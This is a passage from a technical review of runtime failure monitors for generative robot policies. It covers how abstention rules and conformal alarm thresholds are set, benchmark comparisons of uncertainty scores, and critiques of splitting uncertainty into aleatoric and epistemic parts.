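Yuan and colleagues write that a robot should not always stop when it detects uncertainty. They mainly want it to choose a more useful response, but stopping can also cause harm. An inverted pendulum, the system in Menda and colleagues' experiment, falls over if the motor stops applying torque. An arm pouring from a jug keeps pouring if it freezes with the jug tilted. In the abstention rule, $\lambda$ depends on the situation, so a monitor that uses one value for the whole task will sometimes stop the robot when stopping does harm.

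Suppose the arm is pouring, the total variance is 4, and freezing has a loss of 10 because the glass will overflow. A rule with $\lambda = 3$ would freeze the arm, and the loss would be 6 higher than if it carried on. If turning the jug upright and setting it down has a loss of 1, it is better than either. The robot should compare all its available responses and choose the one with the lowest loss.

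These drawbacks depend on when the robot decides. Izzo and colleagues' robot decides while the arm is still at rest, when doing nothing is usually safe, but it can't react if a person moves the cup halfway through the task. A monitor that runs throughout the task can react, but it may trigger when the gripper is holding something hot or heavy. Even if the robot calls a person, it still needs a safe fallback until that person has understood the scene and taken control.

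The fallback should not rely on the policy whose predictions caused the alarm. In Choi and colleagues' highway experiment, the car switched to a cautious rule-based controller and kept driving. A robot arm could similarly follow a fixed routine in which it levels whatever it is holding, retraces its path and stops. Even a fixed routine needs testing from many points in the task, since something may now be blocking the way back.

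## Setting the alarm threshold and how many failures it catches

The abstention rules compare a variance with a penalty in the same units. Most scores that a robot can compute for a large policy can't be compared with a penalty this way, because their size depends on an arbitrary noise strength or on the number of solver steps. Engineers therefore set the threshold from recorded rollouts (complete attempts at a task). They rarely have many recorded failures, since deliberately causing failures can damage the robot, so the usual method needs only successful rollouts.

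### A threshold from successful rollouts

The method is called split conformal prediction. For a tolerated false-alarm rate $\alpha$, it works as follows:

1. Collect $N$ successful rollouts that played no part in fitting the monitor or choosing its settings.
2. Compute the score at every prediction, with the same smoothing as in deployment, and record the highest score in each rollout.
3. Sort the $N$ highest scores from smallest to largest.
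4. Use the $k$-th smallest as the threshold, where $k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ and the brackets mean rounding up.
5. In deployment, raise an alarm as soon as the score exceeds the threshold.

In simulation, Lee and Har use 50 rollouts and $\alpha = 0.05$. Since $51 \times 0.95 = 48.45$, which rounds up to 49, the threshold is the 49th smallest value, or the second highest. If we rank a new successful rollout's highest score among the other 50, it is equally likely to take any of the 51 ranks. It causes a false alarm only if it ranks 50th or 51st, which has probability 2/51, or 3.9%. This assumes that the rollouts are exchangeable, meaning that the new one comes from the same conditions as the others and only chance determines which one is new.

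With 18 rollouts, the formula sets the threshold at the 19th smallest of 18 values, which doesn't exist, so no finite threshold guarantees a rate of 5%. In general, $N$ must be at least $1/\alpha - 1$, which is 19 rollouts for 5% and 99 for 1%. Lee and Har calibrate with 20 rollouts on their real robot arm, so their threshold is the highest of the 20 scores, and a single odd rollout can raise it a lot.

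The bound also holds only on average over calibration sets. If the rollouts are independent, a threshold calibrated on 50 of them has a 28% chance of causing false alarms in more than 5% of future successful rollouts, and a 3% chance of causing them in more than 10%. With 20 calibration rollouts, these chances are 36% and 12%.

Step 2 uses the highest score because the monitor has many chances to raise a false alarm during a rollout. If the threshold were instead the 95th percentile of all individual scores, and the scores were independent, a rollout with 50 predictions would have a 92% chance of at least one score above it. Neighbouring scores are similar, so the actual chance would be lower, but still far above 5%.

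Römer, Kobras and colleagues measured this effect with their monitor, FIPER, in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025). They compared one constant threshold, calibrated on the highest scores, with separate thresholds for each moment of the task, which don't account for the repeated chances to raise an alarm. The constant threshold caught 59% of failures and stopped 13% of successful rollouts, while the separate thresholds caught 91% and stopped 35%.

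A threshold that changes over time can keep the guarantee if its calibration covers the whole rollout. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) uses such a threshold, a band that follows the typical course of the score in successful rollouts. In FIPER, a band stopped 16% of successes and caught 72% of failures. Lee and Har still prefer a constant threshold, because a changed scene can slow the robot down, so its tenth prediction may come from a different part of the task than the tenth prediction in the calibration rollouts.

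### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers false alarms on successful rollouts like those used for calibration, but not missed failures. A monitor that drew one random number per rollout as its score would satisfy the guarantee, yet with 50 calibration rollouts it would catch only 3.9% of failures. Römer, Kobras and colleagues point out that a bound on missed failures would require failure data.

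The guarantee also doesn't hold under distribution shift, which is when an alarm is most useful. In their 2026 work on velocity-field disagreement, Römer and colleagues aimed for a false-alarm rate of about 10%. In Push-T, a simulated task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into a target area, the test conditions matched the calibration conditions. The monitor stopped 11% of successful rollouts and caught only 38% of the failures. LIBERO-Plus is a set of simulated household tasks with changed cameras, lighting or object positions. With thresholds from the unchanged tasks, the monitor stopped 34% of successful rollouts there, and 46% when the camera had moved.

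*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) has the same problem with tasks missing from the calibration set. Its scores on successful rollouts looked similar for familiar and new tasks, which is encouraging, but this result covers only the tasks tested.

Rounding matters when the calibration set is small. Römer and colleagues describe their threshold as the 0.9-quantile of each rollout's highest score, and on the real robot they had ten calibration rollouts per task. Taken literally, the threshold is the ninth of ten values, and a new successful rollout has a 2/11 (18%) chance of exceeding it. The conformal formula sets the threshold at the tenth value, which reduces that chance to 9%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) also uses an uncorrected quantile, so it treats its false-alarm level as approximate.

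Pooling tasks can also hide differences in their false-alarm rates. Lee and Har calibrate one threshold on ten tasks, with five rollouts from each. If one task normally has much higher scores than the rest, the monitor could stop half of that task's successful rollouts and none from the other tasks, and the overall false-alarm rate would still be 5%. A separate threshold for each task avoids this but needs at least 19 rollouts per task for a 5% false-alarm rate.

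A robot that monitors the aleatoric and epistemic terms separately needs two thresholds. If either alarm can stop the robot and each has a false-alarm rate of 5%, the combined rate can reach 10%. Setting each rate to 2.5% keeps the combined rate at or below 5%, but requires at least 39 calibration rollouts. If the robot stops only when both alarms are on, the combined rate can't exceed that of either alarm.

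FIPER uses the second rule, stopping the robot only if the observations look unfamiliar and the sampled actions also have high entropy. With constant thresholds, requiring both signals instead of either one lowered the share of successful runs stopped from 57% to 13%, but also lowered the share of failures caught from 93% to 59%.

### Perturbed weights against repeated sampling

Lee and Har tested failure detection on LIBERO-PRO, which changes the objects' positions, their appearance or the surroundings in simulated household tasks. They ran the VLA π0.5 500 times on each of 12 groups of tasks, for 6,000 runs in all. Its success rate ranged from 11% to 97.8% across the groups.

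Their own score is the variance across the actions of the original policy and four copies with randomly perturbed weights. The most direct comparison is repeated sampling, which computes the same variance from five actions of the unperturbed policy, each generated with different noise. A third score, action entropy, uses the same five samples but divides space into cells and measures how widely the predicted gripper positions are spread over them.

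They also tested two novelty detectors, which measure how unusual the policy's internal representation is. One, random network distillation, trains a small network to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on familiar inputs, and its copying error tends to be large on unfamiliar ones. The other measures the distance from the current representation to the nearest cluster of familiar ones.

| Score | AUROC, simulation | Balanced accuracy, simulation | AUROC, real arm | Balanced accuracy, real arm |
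|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight perturbation | 0.866 | 0.760 | 0.862 | 0.825 |
| Action entropy | 0.843 | 0.706 | 0.716 | 0.725 |
| Repeated sampling | 0.814 | 0.712 | 0.803 | 0.800 |
| Random network distillation | 0.736 | 0.630 | 0.948 | 0.908 |
| Distance to clusters | 0.625 | 0.568 | 0.822 | 0.733 |

Weight perturbation had a higher AUROC than repeated sampling in all 12 groups. Its average was also higher than that of action entropy, but action entropy was better in six of the 12 groups, including all three groups of long tasks. Most of the difference in the averages comes from one group, in which objects had moved and weight perturbation reached 0.640 against 0.428 for action entropy. Without that group, the averages are 0.886 for weight perturbation and 0.880 for action entropy.

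More perturbed copies helped only a little. With just one copy besides the original, the average AUROC was already 0.852.

On the real arm, the policy had learned to put a green cup into a box, and random network distillation did best when the test used a black cup instead. Lee and Har suggest that novelty is a better sign of failure when there is only one task and little else changes. In simulation, the same detector ranged from 0.968 in one group to 0.542 in another, so its result on the arm may not carry over to a robot with many tasks.

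The real-world test had only 20 failures and 30 successes, so an AUROC of 0.862 has a standard error of about 0.06 by a common approximation. That is roughly the difference in AUROC between weight perturbation and repeated sampling. The 12 simulated groups are better evidence that perturbing the weights helps.

### Why scatter within one model predicts failure

On average, repeated sampling came within about 0.05 of weight perturbation, and action entropy came even closer. This is a smaller gap than one might expect, because repeated sampling keeps the weights fixed, so its score is aleatoric and might be expected to miss failures caused by too little data.

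This is partly because a network's spread is unreliable where it has no data. Training doesn't force a flow-matching policy to turn all noise into the same action far from the demonstrations, so its samples there may scatter. Keller and colleagues found that when seven of ten tasks had no demonstrations, SmolVLA's sampled actions were more spread out on those seven, and their entropy ranked the tasks by lack of demonstrations with a correlation of 0.64. Once every task had some demonstrations, the correlation fell to 0.21, compared with 0.82 for velocity-field disagreement. Action entropy may therefore work as a warning about missing data only while the gaps are large.

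Noise can also cause failures directly. If a policy grasps a cup correctly with most noise arrays but knocks it over with some, its sampled actions vary and the robot sometimes fails, however much data the policy was trained on. AUROC counts a warning as correct whether the failure came from noise or from missing knowledge. Keller and colleagues point out that the same is true of abstaining in general, since rejecting ambiguous inputs lowers the error rate on the rest even if the score contains no information about missing knowledge.

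Rollout length may also contribute. Lee and Har score each rollout by its highest value, and failed rollouts often run until the time limit. On the real arm, for instance, they count a rollout as failed if the task is unfinished after 35 predictions. Suppose the scores were independent random numbers, and a success took 20 predictions and a failure 40. The highest of the 60 scores would come from the failure two times out of three, so a meaningless score would have an AUROC of 0.67. Real scores are correlated over time, which weakens the effect. Length alone also doesn't guarantee a good result, since the AUROC of the cluster distance fell to 0.362 in one group. It would still be worth recomputing the AUROC with the same number of predictions from every rollout.

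The shared-noise score from weight perturbation isn't purely epistemic either, because it includes the interaction between weights and noise. A high failure-detection AUROC is therefore a reason to use a score as an alarm, but only weak evidence that the score is epistemic.

### Choosing the perturbation strength

The results for weight perturbation also depend on the strength $\sigma$ of the perturbation. On the real arm, Lee and Har tried five values, using rollouts with the familiar green cup:

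| $\sigma$ | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.720 | 0.750 | 0.740 | 0.655 | 0.400 |

At 0.30, successes tended to score higher than failures. But with ten failures and twenty successes, 0.400 is within about one standard error of chance, so the score is probably uninformative at that strength rather than reliably wrong. The differences among the first three values are also too small to mean much.

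An engineer can't safely copy $\sigma$ from one robot to another, even for the same VLA. In simulation, $\sigma = 0.6$ was best for π0.5, with an AUROC of 0.892 on unchanged tasks. Half that value ruined the score on the real arm, where the same VLA had been fine-tuned on 50 demonstrations. OpenVLA-OFT, in which Lee and Har perturb different layers, did best at $\sigma = 0.05$, with an AUROC of 0.958.

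The collapse probably happens because strong perturbations damage the policy everywhere. The copies then disagree about familiar reaches too, and their disagreement no longer depends on how much data the policy had. Römer and colleagues observed a similar drop when they added noise to all the weights of SmolVLA. Balanced accuracy was 66% to 68% over a range of moderate noise strengths, but less than 46% when the noise in the vision-language backbone had half the standard deviation of the weights.

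Lee and Har chose $\sigma$ using labelled failures that they kept separate from the test rollouts, so their test is fair. Römer and colleagues searched a grid of eight noise strengths for the backbone and eight for the action expert, but they don't describe using a separate set of rollouts for this search, so their 68% may be somewhat optimistic.

An engineer with no failure data could choose the largest $\sigma$ at which the perturbed copies still reproduce held-out demonstrations well. This would avoid the worst settings, though neither paper tests it.

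### Velocity-field disagreement against novelty detectors

Römer and colleagues compared the disagreement between two fine-tuned policies' velocity fields against four other scores. They tested the scores on Push-T, LIBERO-Plus and a real arm that placed a bowl on a plate, stacked bowls and put a toy brick into a drawer. The real scenes had unfamiliar objects, such as fruit or a pan, in the background.

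Averaged over the three settings, velocity-field disagreement had a balanced accuracy of 72%. The best alternative was logpZO, at 64%. It is a novelty detector that fits a flow-matching model to familiar observations and measures how improbable a new one is. Random network distillation reached 62% and action entropy 61%. STAC, which compares the overlapping parts of successive action chunks, reached 56%.

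Velocity-field disagreement has an advantage over the novelty detectors because it raises fewer false alarms. It raised no alarm in 81% of successful rollouts, compared with 58% for logpZO and 54% for random network distillation. However, it caught fewer failures, about 63% on average, compared with roughly 70% for each of the other two.

Novelty detectors cause false stops because unfamiliar things are often harmless. A pan in the background changes the camera image, but the robot may still place the bowl correctly. Novelty and failure were only loosely related when Keller and colleagues altered the inputs of SmolVLA. One of their kernel heads almost perfectly detected some changes that lowered the success rate by less than 20 points and others that made the policy fail every time. Disagreement between two policies depends on their actions, so a change that affects neither policy's actions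 doesn't raise it.

The averages don't show how much the results differed between tasks. On the real arm, velocity-field disagreement caught 86% of failures when placing the bowl, 64% when stacking and 30% with the drawer, with false-stop rates of 29%, 1% and 10% respectively. These rates are imprecise because each task had only about 50 rollouts, but an engineer who tested only the bowl task would have greatly overestimated how many drawer failures the monitor catches.

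### Accuracy against inference time

More models improve detection but delay each prediction. Römer and colleagues measured both on the real robot's rollouts, where SmolVLA alone needs 170 milliseconds per prediction:

| Models compared | Velocities compared | Balanced accuracy | Added time | Total relative to one policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 8 chunks, 4 flow times | 78% | 251 ms | 2.48× |
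| Two | 8 chunks, 4 flow times | 73% | 89 ms | 1.53× |
| Two | 8 chunks, 1 flow time | 72% | 49 ms | 1.29× |
| Two | 1 chunk, 1 flow time | 70% | 32 ms | 1.19× |
| Policy and perturbed copy | 1 chunk, 1 flow time | 68% | 29 ms | 1.17× |

Going from two models to four improved failure detection by five percentage points. It also added 162 milliseconds and required training and storing two more policies. Replacing the second trained policy with a perturbed copy lowered detection by two points but avoided a fine-tuning run. Perturbing only the action expert would be faster, at 1.08 times the original time, because the copy could reuse the processed images, but this method's balanced accuracy never exceeded 62%.

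Whether 251 milliseconds matter depends on how often the robot predicts. This arm executes 15 actions at 15 per second before it predicts again, so it has one second for each prediction. Even the four-model version, which takes 421 milliseconds, fits into that second if the computer works while the arm moves. A robot that predicts five times a second would have only 200 milliseconds for each prediction. It would have to use one of the versions with two models and a single chunk, or the perturbed copy, and these take about 200 milliseconds, which leaves almost no margin.

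### Missed failures and false stops

Balanced accuracy gives failures and successes equal weight, but an operator usually sees many more successes. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 attempts and would fail in 50 of them. If the rates from the real arm carry over, the operator can expect roughly the following:

| Monitor | Failures caught | Failures missed | False stops | Share of alarms that are right |
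|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity-field disagreement | 30 | 20 | 124 | 20% |
| logpZO | 45 | 5 | 485 | 8% |
| Random network distillation | 49 | 1 | 570 | 8% |
| Action entropy | 11 | 39 | 143 | 7% |

Four out of five alarms from velocity-field disagreement are false, although its false-stop rate is only 13%. The monitor is worth using if a missed failure is worse than about four false stops. That is plausible if the robot might break a glass bottle, but less so if it might only drop a sponge.

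Switching to logpZO would catch 15 more failures at the price of 361 more false stops, so it pays only if a missed failure costs more than 24 false stops. In Römer and colleagues' own test, the robot failed in 44% of attempts, and the same switch would pay above a ratio of 1.6. The best monitor for a new robot that fails half the time may therefore be the wrong one a year later, when it rarely fails. (This leaves out the time of each alarm and assumes that a stop prevents the failure.)

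On the real arm, velocity-field disagreement also raised its correct alarms later than the novelty detectors did. Its alarms came after 51% of the longest rollout's duration on average, compared with 14% for logpZO and 16% for random network distillation. If the longest rollout has 500 steps, which take 33 seconds, that is about 17 seconds for velocity-field disagreement and five for the novelty detectors. Unfamiliar background objects are visible from the start, while two policies may begin to disagree only when the gripper reaches the difficult part of the task.

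Römer and colleagues therefore also report timestep-wise accuracy, which gives less credit to later alarms, so a failure caught halfway through counts as half a detection. By this measure, the average lead of velocity-field disagreement over logpZO shrinks from eight points to about one, and on the real arm logpZO leads, 64% to 58%.

In Lee and Har's simulations, correct alarms came on average 56% of the way through the rollout with weight perturbation and 49% with repeated sampling. These averages include only failures that the monitor caught. They also exclude groups of tasks in which it caught too few failures or stopped too many successful rollouts, so the two averages don't cover the same tasks. A lower threshold also tends to trigger alarms earlier, but it causes more false stops.

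For an operator, the time between the alarm and the failure matters more than how far into the rollout the alarm comes. An alarm at the halfway point is useless if the cup has already fallen over. Lee and Har show individual cases where the alarm came in time, such as when a robot had picked up a bowl and was about to put it where the plate used to be. *LM-X* measures the lead time, which averages 1.54 seconds, or 0.93 seconds without large-scale pretraining. That may be enough for an automatic stop, but hardly for a person to look up, understand the scene and take over. A monitor that waits for several high scores in a row would use up all of that time on an arm that predicts once a second.

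## Testing the split where the true noise is known

A score can predict failures well without measuring the kind of variance it is named after. To check whether the aleatoric term matches the spread in the demonstrators' actions, we need to know that spread, and we can't get it from a robot's log. The log has only one demonstrated action for each camera image, and no two images are identical, so we can't compute the variance of the actions for a fixed observation. If the policy's prediction is 3 cm from the demonstrated action, the demonstrator may have reached a little differently that time or the policy may be wrong, and we can't tell which from the recorded error.

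*Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) therefore recommends simulation, where we choose the function and the noise and can draw as many datasets as we like.

### A test with a known answer

The simplest test has one cup position and a formula for the answer. Suppose the demonstrated reaches have a known noise variance of 4 cm², and the mean reach has a prior variance of 100 cm². After $n$ demonstrations, the exact epistemic term is $1/(1/100 + n/4)$. It starts at 100 cm² and falls to 0.99 after four demonstrations and 0.04 after a hundred, while the aleatoric term stays at 4. Code that computes the split should reproduce these numbers when given draws from the exact posterior.

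A test of neural networks needs a function that is harder to learn:

1. Draw $N$ inputs and compute their outputs from a known function $f(x)$ plus noise with a known variance $\sigma^2(x)$.
2. Train the networks in the same way as for the robot.
3. On a grid of inputs, compute both terms and the squared error of the networks' average prediction, $(\bar f - f)^2$.
4. Compare the aleatoric term with $\sigma^2(x)$ at each input, since errors can cancel in an average over all inputs.
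5. Repeat with more data, and with several new datasets of the same size.

Jiménez and colleagues use a function that is difficult on one side and noisy on the other:

$$y = \sin\!\left(\frac{1}{5(x+0.16)^3}\right) + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, x^4),$$

with $x$ between 0 and 1. For $x$ below 0.4, the sine goes through about seven and a half oscillations and there is little noise. Above 0.4 the curve is smooth, but the noise grows until its standard deviation reaches 1. The inputs come from a Beta(1.2, 0.5) distribution, which puts most of them on the noisy side. Of 100 training points, only about three fall below $x = 0.1$, where the sine completes six oscillations. A correct split would therefore be mostly epistemic on the left and mostly aleatoric on the right.

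### How an error in the mean turns into noise

The networks in this test have Gaussian heads, so the variance they learn is ideally the average squared error around the predicted mean $\hat f(x)$. Since $y = f + \varepsilon$, this is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat f)^2\big] = (f-\hat f)^2 + 2(f-\hat f)\,\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon] + \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon^2] = (f-\hat f)^2 + \sigma^2 .$$

The middle term vanishes because the noise averages zero. The learned variance is therefore the true noise plus the squared error of the mean. (The main text of the paper prints the result as $\mathbb{E}[(y-\hat f)^2] + \sigma^2$, which counts the noise twice if $y$ is the noisy output. Its appendix has the correct formula.)

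The derivation assumes that the error in the mean is independent of the noise in $y$. A network that fits its training data too closely breaks this assumption, and its learned variance comes out too small. For example, if the predicted mean is the average of three demonstrations, the mean squared distance between it and those demonstrations is, in expectation, two thirds of the noise variance.

At $x = 0.1$, the true noise variance is 0.0001. Suppose all networks smooth the oscillations there into a flat line at zero. The square of a sine wave averages 1/2, so the networks learn a variance of about 0.5, which is 5,000 times the true value. They also all predict the same mean, so the epistemic term is zero.

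Jiménez and colleagues found a milder form of this pattern with an ensemble of separately trained networks. On the left side, the predicted mean was wrong, the aleatoric term was too high and the epistemic term was low. With 100 training points, the ensemble's mean was off by 0.147 on average over all test inputs, while the square root of its average epistemic term was about 0.08. With 500 points, these numbers fell to 0.100 and 0.06. The epistemic term shrank as it should, but on the left the ensemble's mean was still wrong and its aleatoric term still too high. A shrinking epistemic term is therefore weak evidence unless one also checks the error of the mean.

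We can also work out what happens to the sum of the two terms. If each ensemble member learns the variance given by the formula, averaging over members gives

$$V_\text{al} = \sigma^2 + (f-\bar f)^2 + V_\text{ep},$$

because the members' average squared error is the squared error of their mean plus their variance around it. The total is then $\sigma^2 + (f-\bar f)^2 + 2V_\text{ep}$, so the disagreement counts twice. But if the members agree on a wrong answer, $V_\text{ep}$ is close to zero and the total is about right, since the expected squared error of the ensemble's mean is $\sigma^2 + (f-\bar f)^2$. A robot that abstains when the total is high would still stop. One that calls for help only when the epistemic term is high would carry on.

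Suppose a thousand demonstrations show a cup in its usual place and twenty show it 10 cm further right. The demonstrators always reach for the cup, with a variance of 1 cm². Five networks have memorised the usual place and reach there in both cases. If the variance output can distinguish the two positions, it learns a variance of about 101 cm² for the displaced cup, which is the 1 cm² of true noise plus the square of the 10 cm error. The epistemic term is about zero because the networks agree. An engineer would wrongly conclude that the demonstrators disagreed and that more demonstrations would not help. The error can persist for a long time because the Gaussian loss corrects the mean slowly wherever the predicted variance is large.

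If no demonstration shows the displaced cup, the variance output is not trained on any errors for that position either. It may stay near 1 cm², in which case both the aleatoric and epistemic terms are low even though the gripper closes on empty table.

A flow-matching policy can make a similar mistake when it fails to distinguish between situations. For example, if it can't distinguish two equally common cup positions 10 cm apart, its samples go to both, and their variance is 25 cm² even if every demonstrator reached straight for the cup.

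### Twenty datasets and ten seeds

The second finding of Jiménez and colleagues concerns what makes trained networks differ. One source is the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. The other is the dataset, since another week of recording would have produced different demonstrations. Write $\gamma$ for the seed and $\mathcal{D}$ for the dataset. The law of total variance separates their effects on the predicted mean:

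$$\operatorname{Var}_{\mathcal{D},\gamma}(\hat f) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\operatorname{Var}_\gamma(\hat f \mid \mathcal{D})\big]}_{\text{seed variation}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_{\mathcal{D}}\big(\mathbb{E}_\gamma[\hat f \mid \mathcal{D}]\big)}_{\text{data variation}} .$$

To measure how predictions vary with both the dataset and the seed, they drew 20 datasets from the known function and trained ten networks with different seeds on each. They call the resulting spread of predictions the reference distribution. They then compared its variance with the epistemic term of an ordinary ensemble, whose ten members were all trained on the same dataset. The ensemble's term was lower than the full reference variance and much closer to the variance from seeds alone.

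Data variation matters most where demonstrations are few. Suppose three people each demonstrate one reach to the far corner, where reaches have a variance of 9 cm². Across different sets of three demonstrators, the average reach has a variance of 3 cm². If all ensemble members learn the average of the same three reaches, their epistemic term is zero. An exact posterior with a weak prior would give about 3 cm² from those same reaches, so the ensemble causes the underestimate, not the use of a single dataset.

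The table gives each method's epistemic term, averaged over the test inputs. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is a slow method for sampling weights from the posterior.

| Method | 100 training points | 500 training points |
|---|---|---|
| Reference distribution | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Independent ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 |
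| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 |

With 100 points, the ensemble's average epistemic term is only a sixth of the reference. This can't be only because the ensemble leaves out data variation. Seed variation was the larger part of the reference at almost every input, so leaving out data variation should usually reduce the term by less than half. A few inputs with very large data variation may dominate the average, or differences in training may contribute. The bootstrap ensemble resamples the data and should do better, but its term was just as low.

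Jiménez and colleagues advise treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on the uncertainty that could be reduced. This is sensible for ensembles and dropout, but the estimates in the last two rows are 29 to 103 times the reference. Jiménez and colleagues attribute such high estimates to a failure to learn the function, so they are not lower bounds.

They repeated the comparison on the durations of 1.2 million real taxi trips in New York. They divided the trips into 100 separate subsets and trained five networks on each. The reference variance, in units of squared log duration, was 0.0129, of which 0.0096 came from differences in random seed and 0.0033 from differences in training data. The ensemble's epistemic term was 0.0083, or 64% of the reference. It was too low for most trips, although the paper gives the share of such trips as about 80% in one place and implies 70% in another.

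Few robotics groups have enough demonstrations to divide them into 100 useful subsets. A group with 1,000 could make five subsets of 200, but the result would describe policies trained on 200 demonstrations rather than 1,000. The group would also need small-sample corrections, because with five seeds per subset, dividing by five instead of four when computing variances would move a fifth of the seed variation into the data part.

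### Data that never reduce the epistemic term

Step 5 of the test has another weakness: whether more data should reduce the epistemic term depends on where the data come from. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with an example that also applies to the cup. Suppose the right way to grasp a cup in the far corner is either from the left or from the right, with equal prior probability, and grasps in the middle of the table provide no information about which is right. A million demonstrations in the middle would then leave the uncertainty about the corner unchanged, while a single demonstration in the corner would remove it.

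The uncertainty is epistemic by the usual formula, since someone who knew the right grasp would have none. But epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as the part that more training data remove, and more data of the same kind wouldn't remove this uncertainty. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data of the same kind can reduce and a part that only data from elsewhere can.

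Rare situations are almost as much of a problem as missing ones. If one demonstration in a thousand shows the corner, there is a 61% chance that none of the first 500 does. A test should therefore add data in a chosen region and check that the epistemic term falls there. Young also gives an example where adding data from familiar regions raises the true epistemic uncertainty elsewhere, so a rise doesn't prove the code is wrong.

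A fall doesn't prove that the code is right, either. Young shows that some training procedures lead all ensemble members to the same predictor, so their disagreement goes to zero while the true uncertainty stays constant. In an experiment, the disagreement fell by three orders of magnitude in this way. For models that fit the training data exactly, Young derives a variance across members of

$$\alpha^2\,\lVert P x_\star \rVert^2,$$

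where $\alpha$ is the scale of the random initial weights and $Px_\star$ is the part of the new input $x_\star$ that the training data leave unconstrained. Doubling $\alpha$ makes the variance four times as large without changing what the data say about the corner. It's worth adding this to the test: retrain the ensemble with a different initial scale, and if the epistemic term changes a lot, don't interpret its value in cm².

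### What unlimited data would remove

The objection in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that the terms only estimate what further data would remove applies even with an exact posterior and a correct model. The part of today's variance that unlimited data would remove is

$$\text{reducible part} = V_\text{now} - \mathbb{E}[V_\infty],$$

where $V_\infty$ is the variance that remains and the average is over the data that might actually arrive. This depends on the learning method and on how we collect the data. The epistemic term uses the current model's guesses about future data instead of the real ones.

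The estimate can be very poor. Suppose that in the toy policy, where $w$ is the probability of passing the bottle on the left, every value of $w$ from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at first. The variance for a given $w$ is $400\,w(1-w)$. If in fact every demonstrator goes left, unlimited data would reduce the variance to zero:

| Demonstrations, all on the left | Total variance | Aleatoric term | Epistemic term | Truly reducible |
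|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 100 |
| 8 | 36 | 32.7 | 3.3 | 36 |

After eight demonstrations, the split attributes 9% of the variance to ignorance, when the correct share is 100%. The calculation is correct, but the epistemic term is right only on average over the posterior for $w$, and the true value of $w$ here is at the extreme.

Bickford Smith and colleagues found similar errors with the entropy version, in simple models that allow exact inference and are guaranteed to converge to the truth with enough data. The errors shrank as data accumulated, which is reassuring for the middle of the table, but the epistemic term matters most where the robot has few demonstrations.

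### When the right order is enough

One reply to these objections is that a robot rarely needs the exact value of the epistemic term. It only needs to rank situations correctly to decide which ones to hand over. Bickford Smith and colleagues' own results give some support to this. Choosing which data to label by mutual information led to better models than choosing by total entropy, even though total entropy was the better estimate of how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove. They suggest that mutual information better predicts what the model will learn from the next few labels.

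Epistemic uncertainty doesn't always have the advantage. Using *probly*, a software package and benchmark, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) found that total uncertainty was at least as good as epistemic uncertainty for choosing which examples to label, both on tabular data and on small images. They caution that the cause may be poor estimates of epistemic uncertainty rather than a flaw in the principle of choosing by it.

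Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, work out what a ranking has to get right. They start from regret, the extra error a predictor makes compared with the best possible one. For squared error, regret is $(\bar f - f)^2$, and the epistemic term is its average over the posterior. They then ask which situations to accept if we want to act as often as possible while keeping both the average error and the average regret below chosen limits. They prove that the best rule accepts a situation when

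$$(1-\lambda)A + \lambda E \le \tau, \qquad \tfrac12 \le \lambda \le 1,$$

where $A$ is the true noise variance, $E$ is the true regret and $\tau$ is a threshold. With $\lambda = 1/2$, the rule ranks situations by total error. With $\lambda = 1$, it ranks them by regret alone, which suits a robot whose helper sees only what the robot sees.

Estimates of $A$ and $E$ are good enough for this rule if some weighted sum of them puts the situations in the correct order. If the epistemic estimate is too large by the same factor everywhere, we can correct for this by reducing its weight. Suppose one situation has $A = 4$ and $E = 1$, and another has $A = 1$ and $E = 3$. The first has the larger total, 5 against 4. If the estimate of $E$ is twice too large, the totals become 6 and 7 and the order is wrong, but halving the weight of $E$ restores the correct order. Finding the right weight requires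 test cases with known answers, or at least recorded outcomes.

Weighting the epistemic term can't correct an error that changes the order of the epistemic estimates. If five networks agree on a wrong target, the regret is 100 cm² but the epistemic term is zero, so the worst situation ranks as the safest. The reply therefore answers the objection about unlimited data as long as the estimates rise and fall with the regret, but it doesn't help when all the networks share an error or when a decision needs the actual size of the term.

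Made-up data allow a direct test of the ranking. The tester sorts the test inputs by the epistemic term, keeps the lowest 10%, 20% and so on, and computes the average regret of those kept. Paplhám and colleagues average this regret over all the shares and rescale it so that 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is a random one. When they compared 14 methods on images that many people had labelled, the methods that ranked regret best were often not the best at detecting unfamiliar images or choosing useful training data. Some methods were among the best at one task and the worst at another, so a ranking that works for one decision may fail for another.

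They also warn against the common practice of rejecting a split because its two terms are strongly correlated, since the true quantities may be correlated too. For example, people demonstrating a task with a robot arm may vary most when they insert a peg, and the policy may also make its largest errors there. Only a comparison with known noise and known regret can distinguish this case from a failed split.

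### Defences of the split from 2026

*Subjective Risk Decomposition* defends the two terms as consequences of choosing a loss. For squared error, take the average squared distance between the actions that the model draws generate and the true mean action. It equals

$$(\bar f - f)^2 + V_\text{ep} + V_\text{al} .$$

We can compute the last two terms from the model, but the first requires knowing the truth. The point about shared errors therefore still holds, since an error in all of the model's draws can't be detected from its predictions alone. But the last two terms have a precise meaning even with limited data.

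The paper also says that the split depends on what the engineer deploys. In the far-corner example, three networks have an aleatoric term of 0.5 cm² and an epistemic term of 0.667 cm². If the engineer will install one of the three but doesn't know which is right, the 0.667 cm² is uncertainty about that choice. If the robot instead picks one of the three at random for every prediction, they form a single random policy, and the whole 1.167 cm² is that policy's randomness. The paper also cites Sale and colleagues (2026), who consider the distinction sound and attribute its problems to the current mathematical frameworks.

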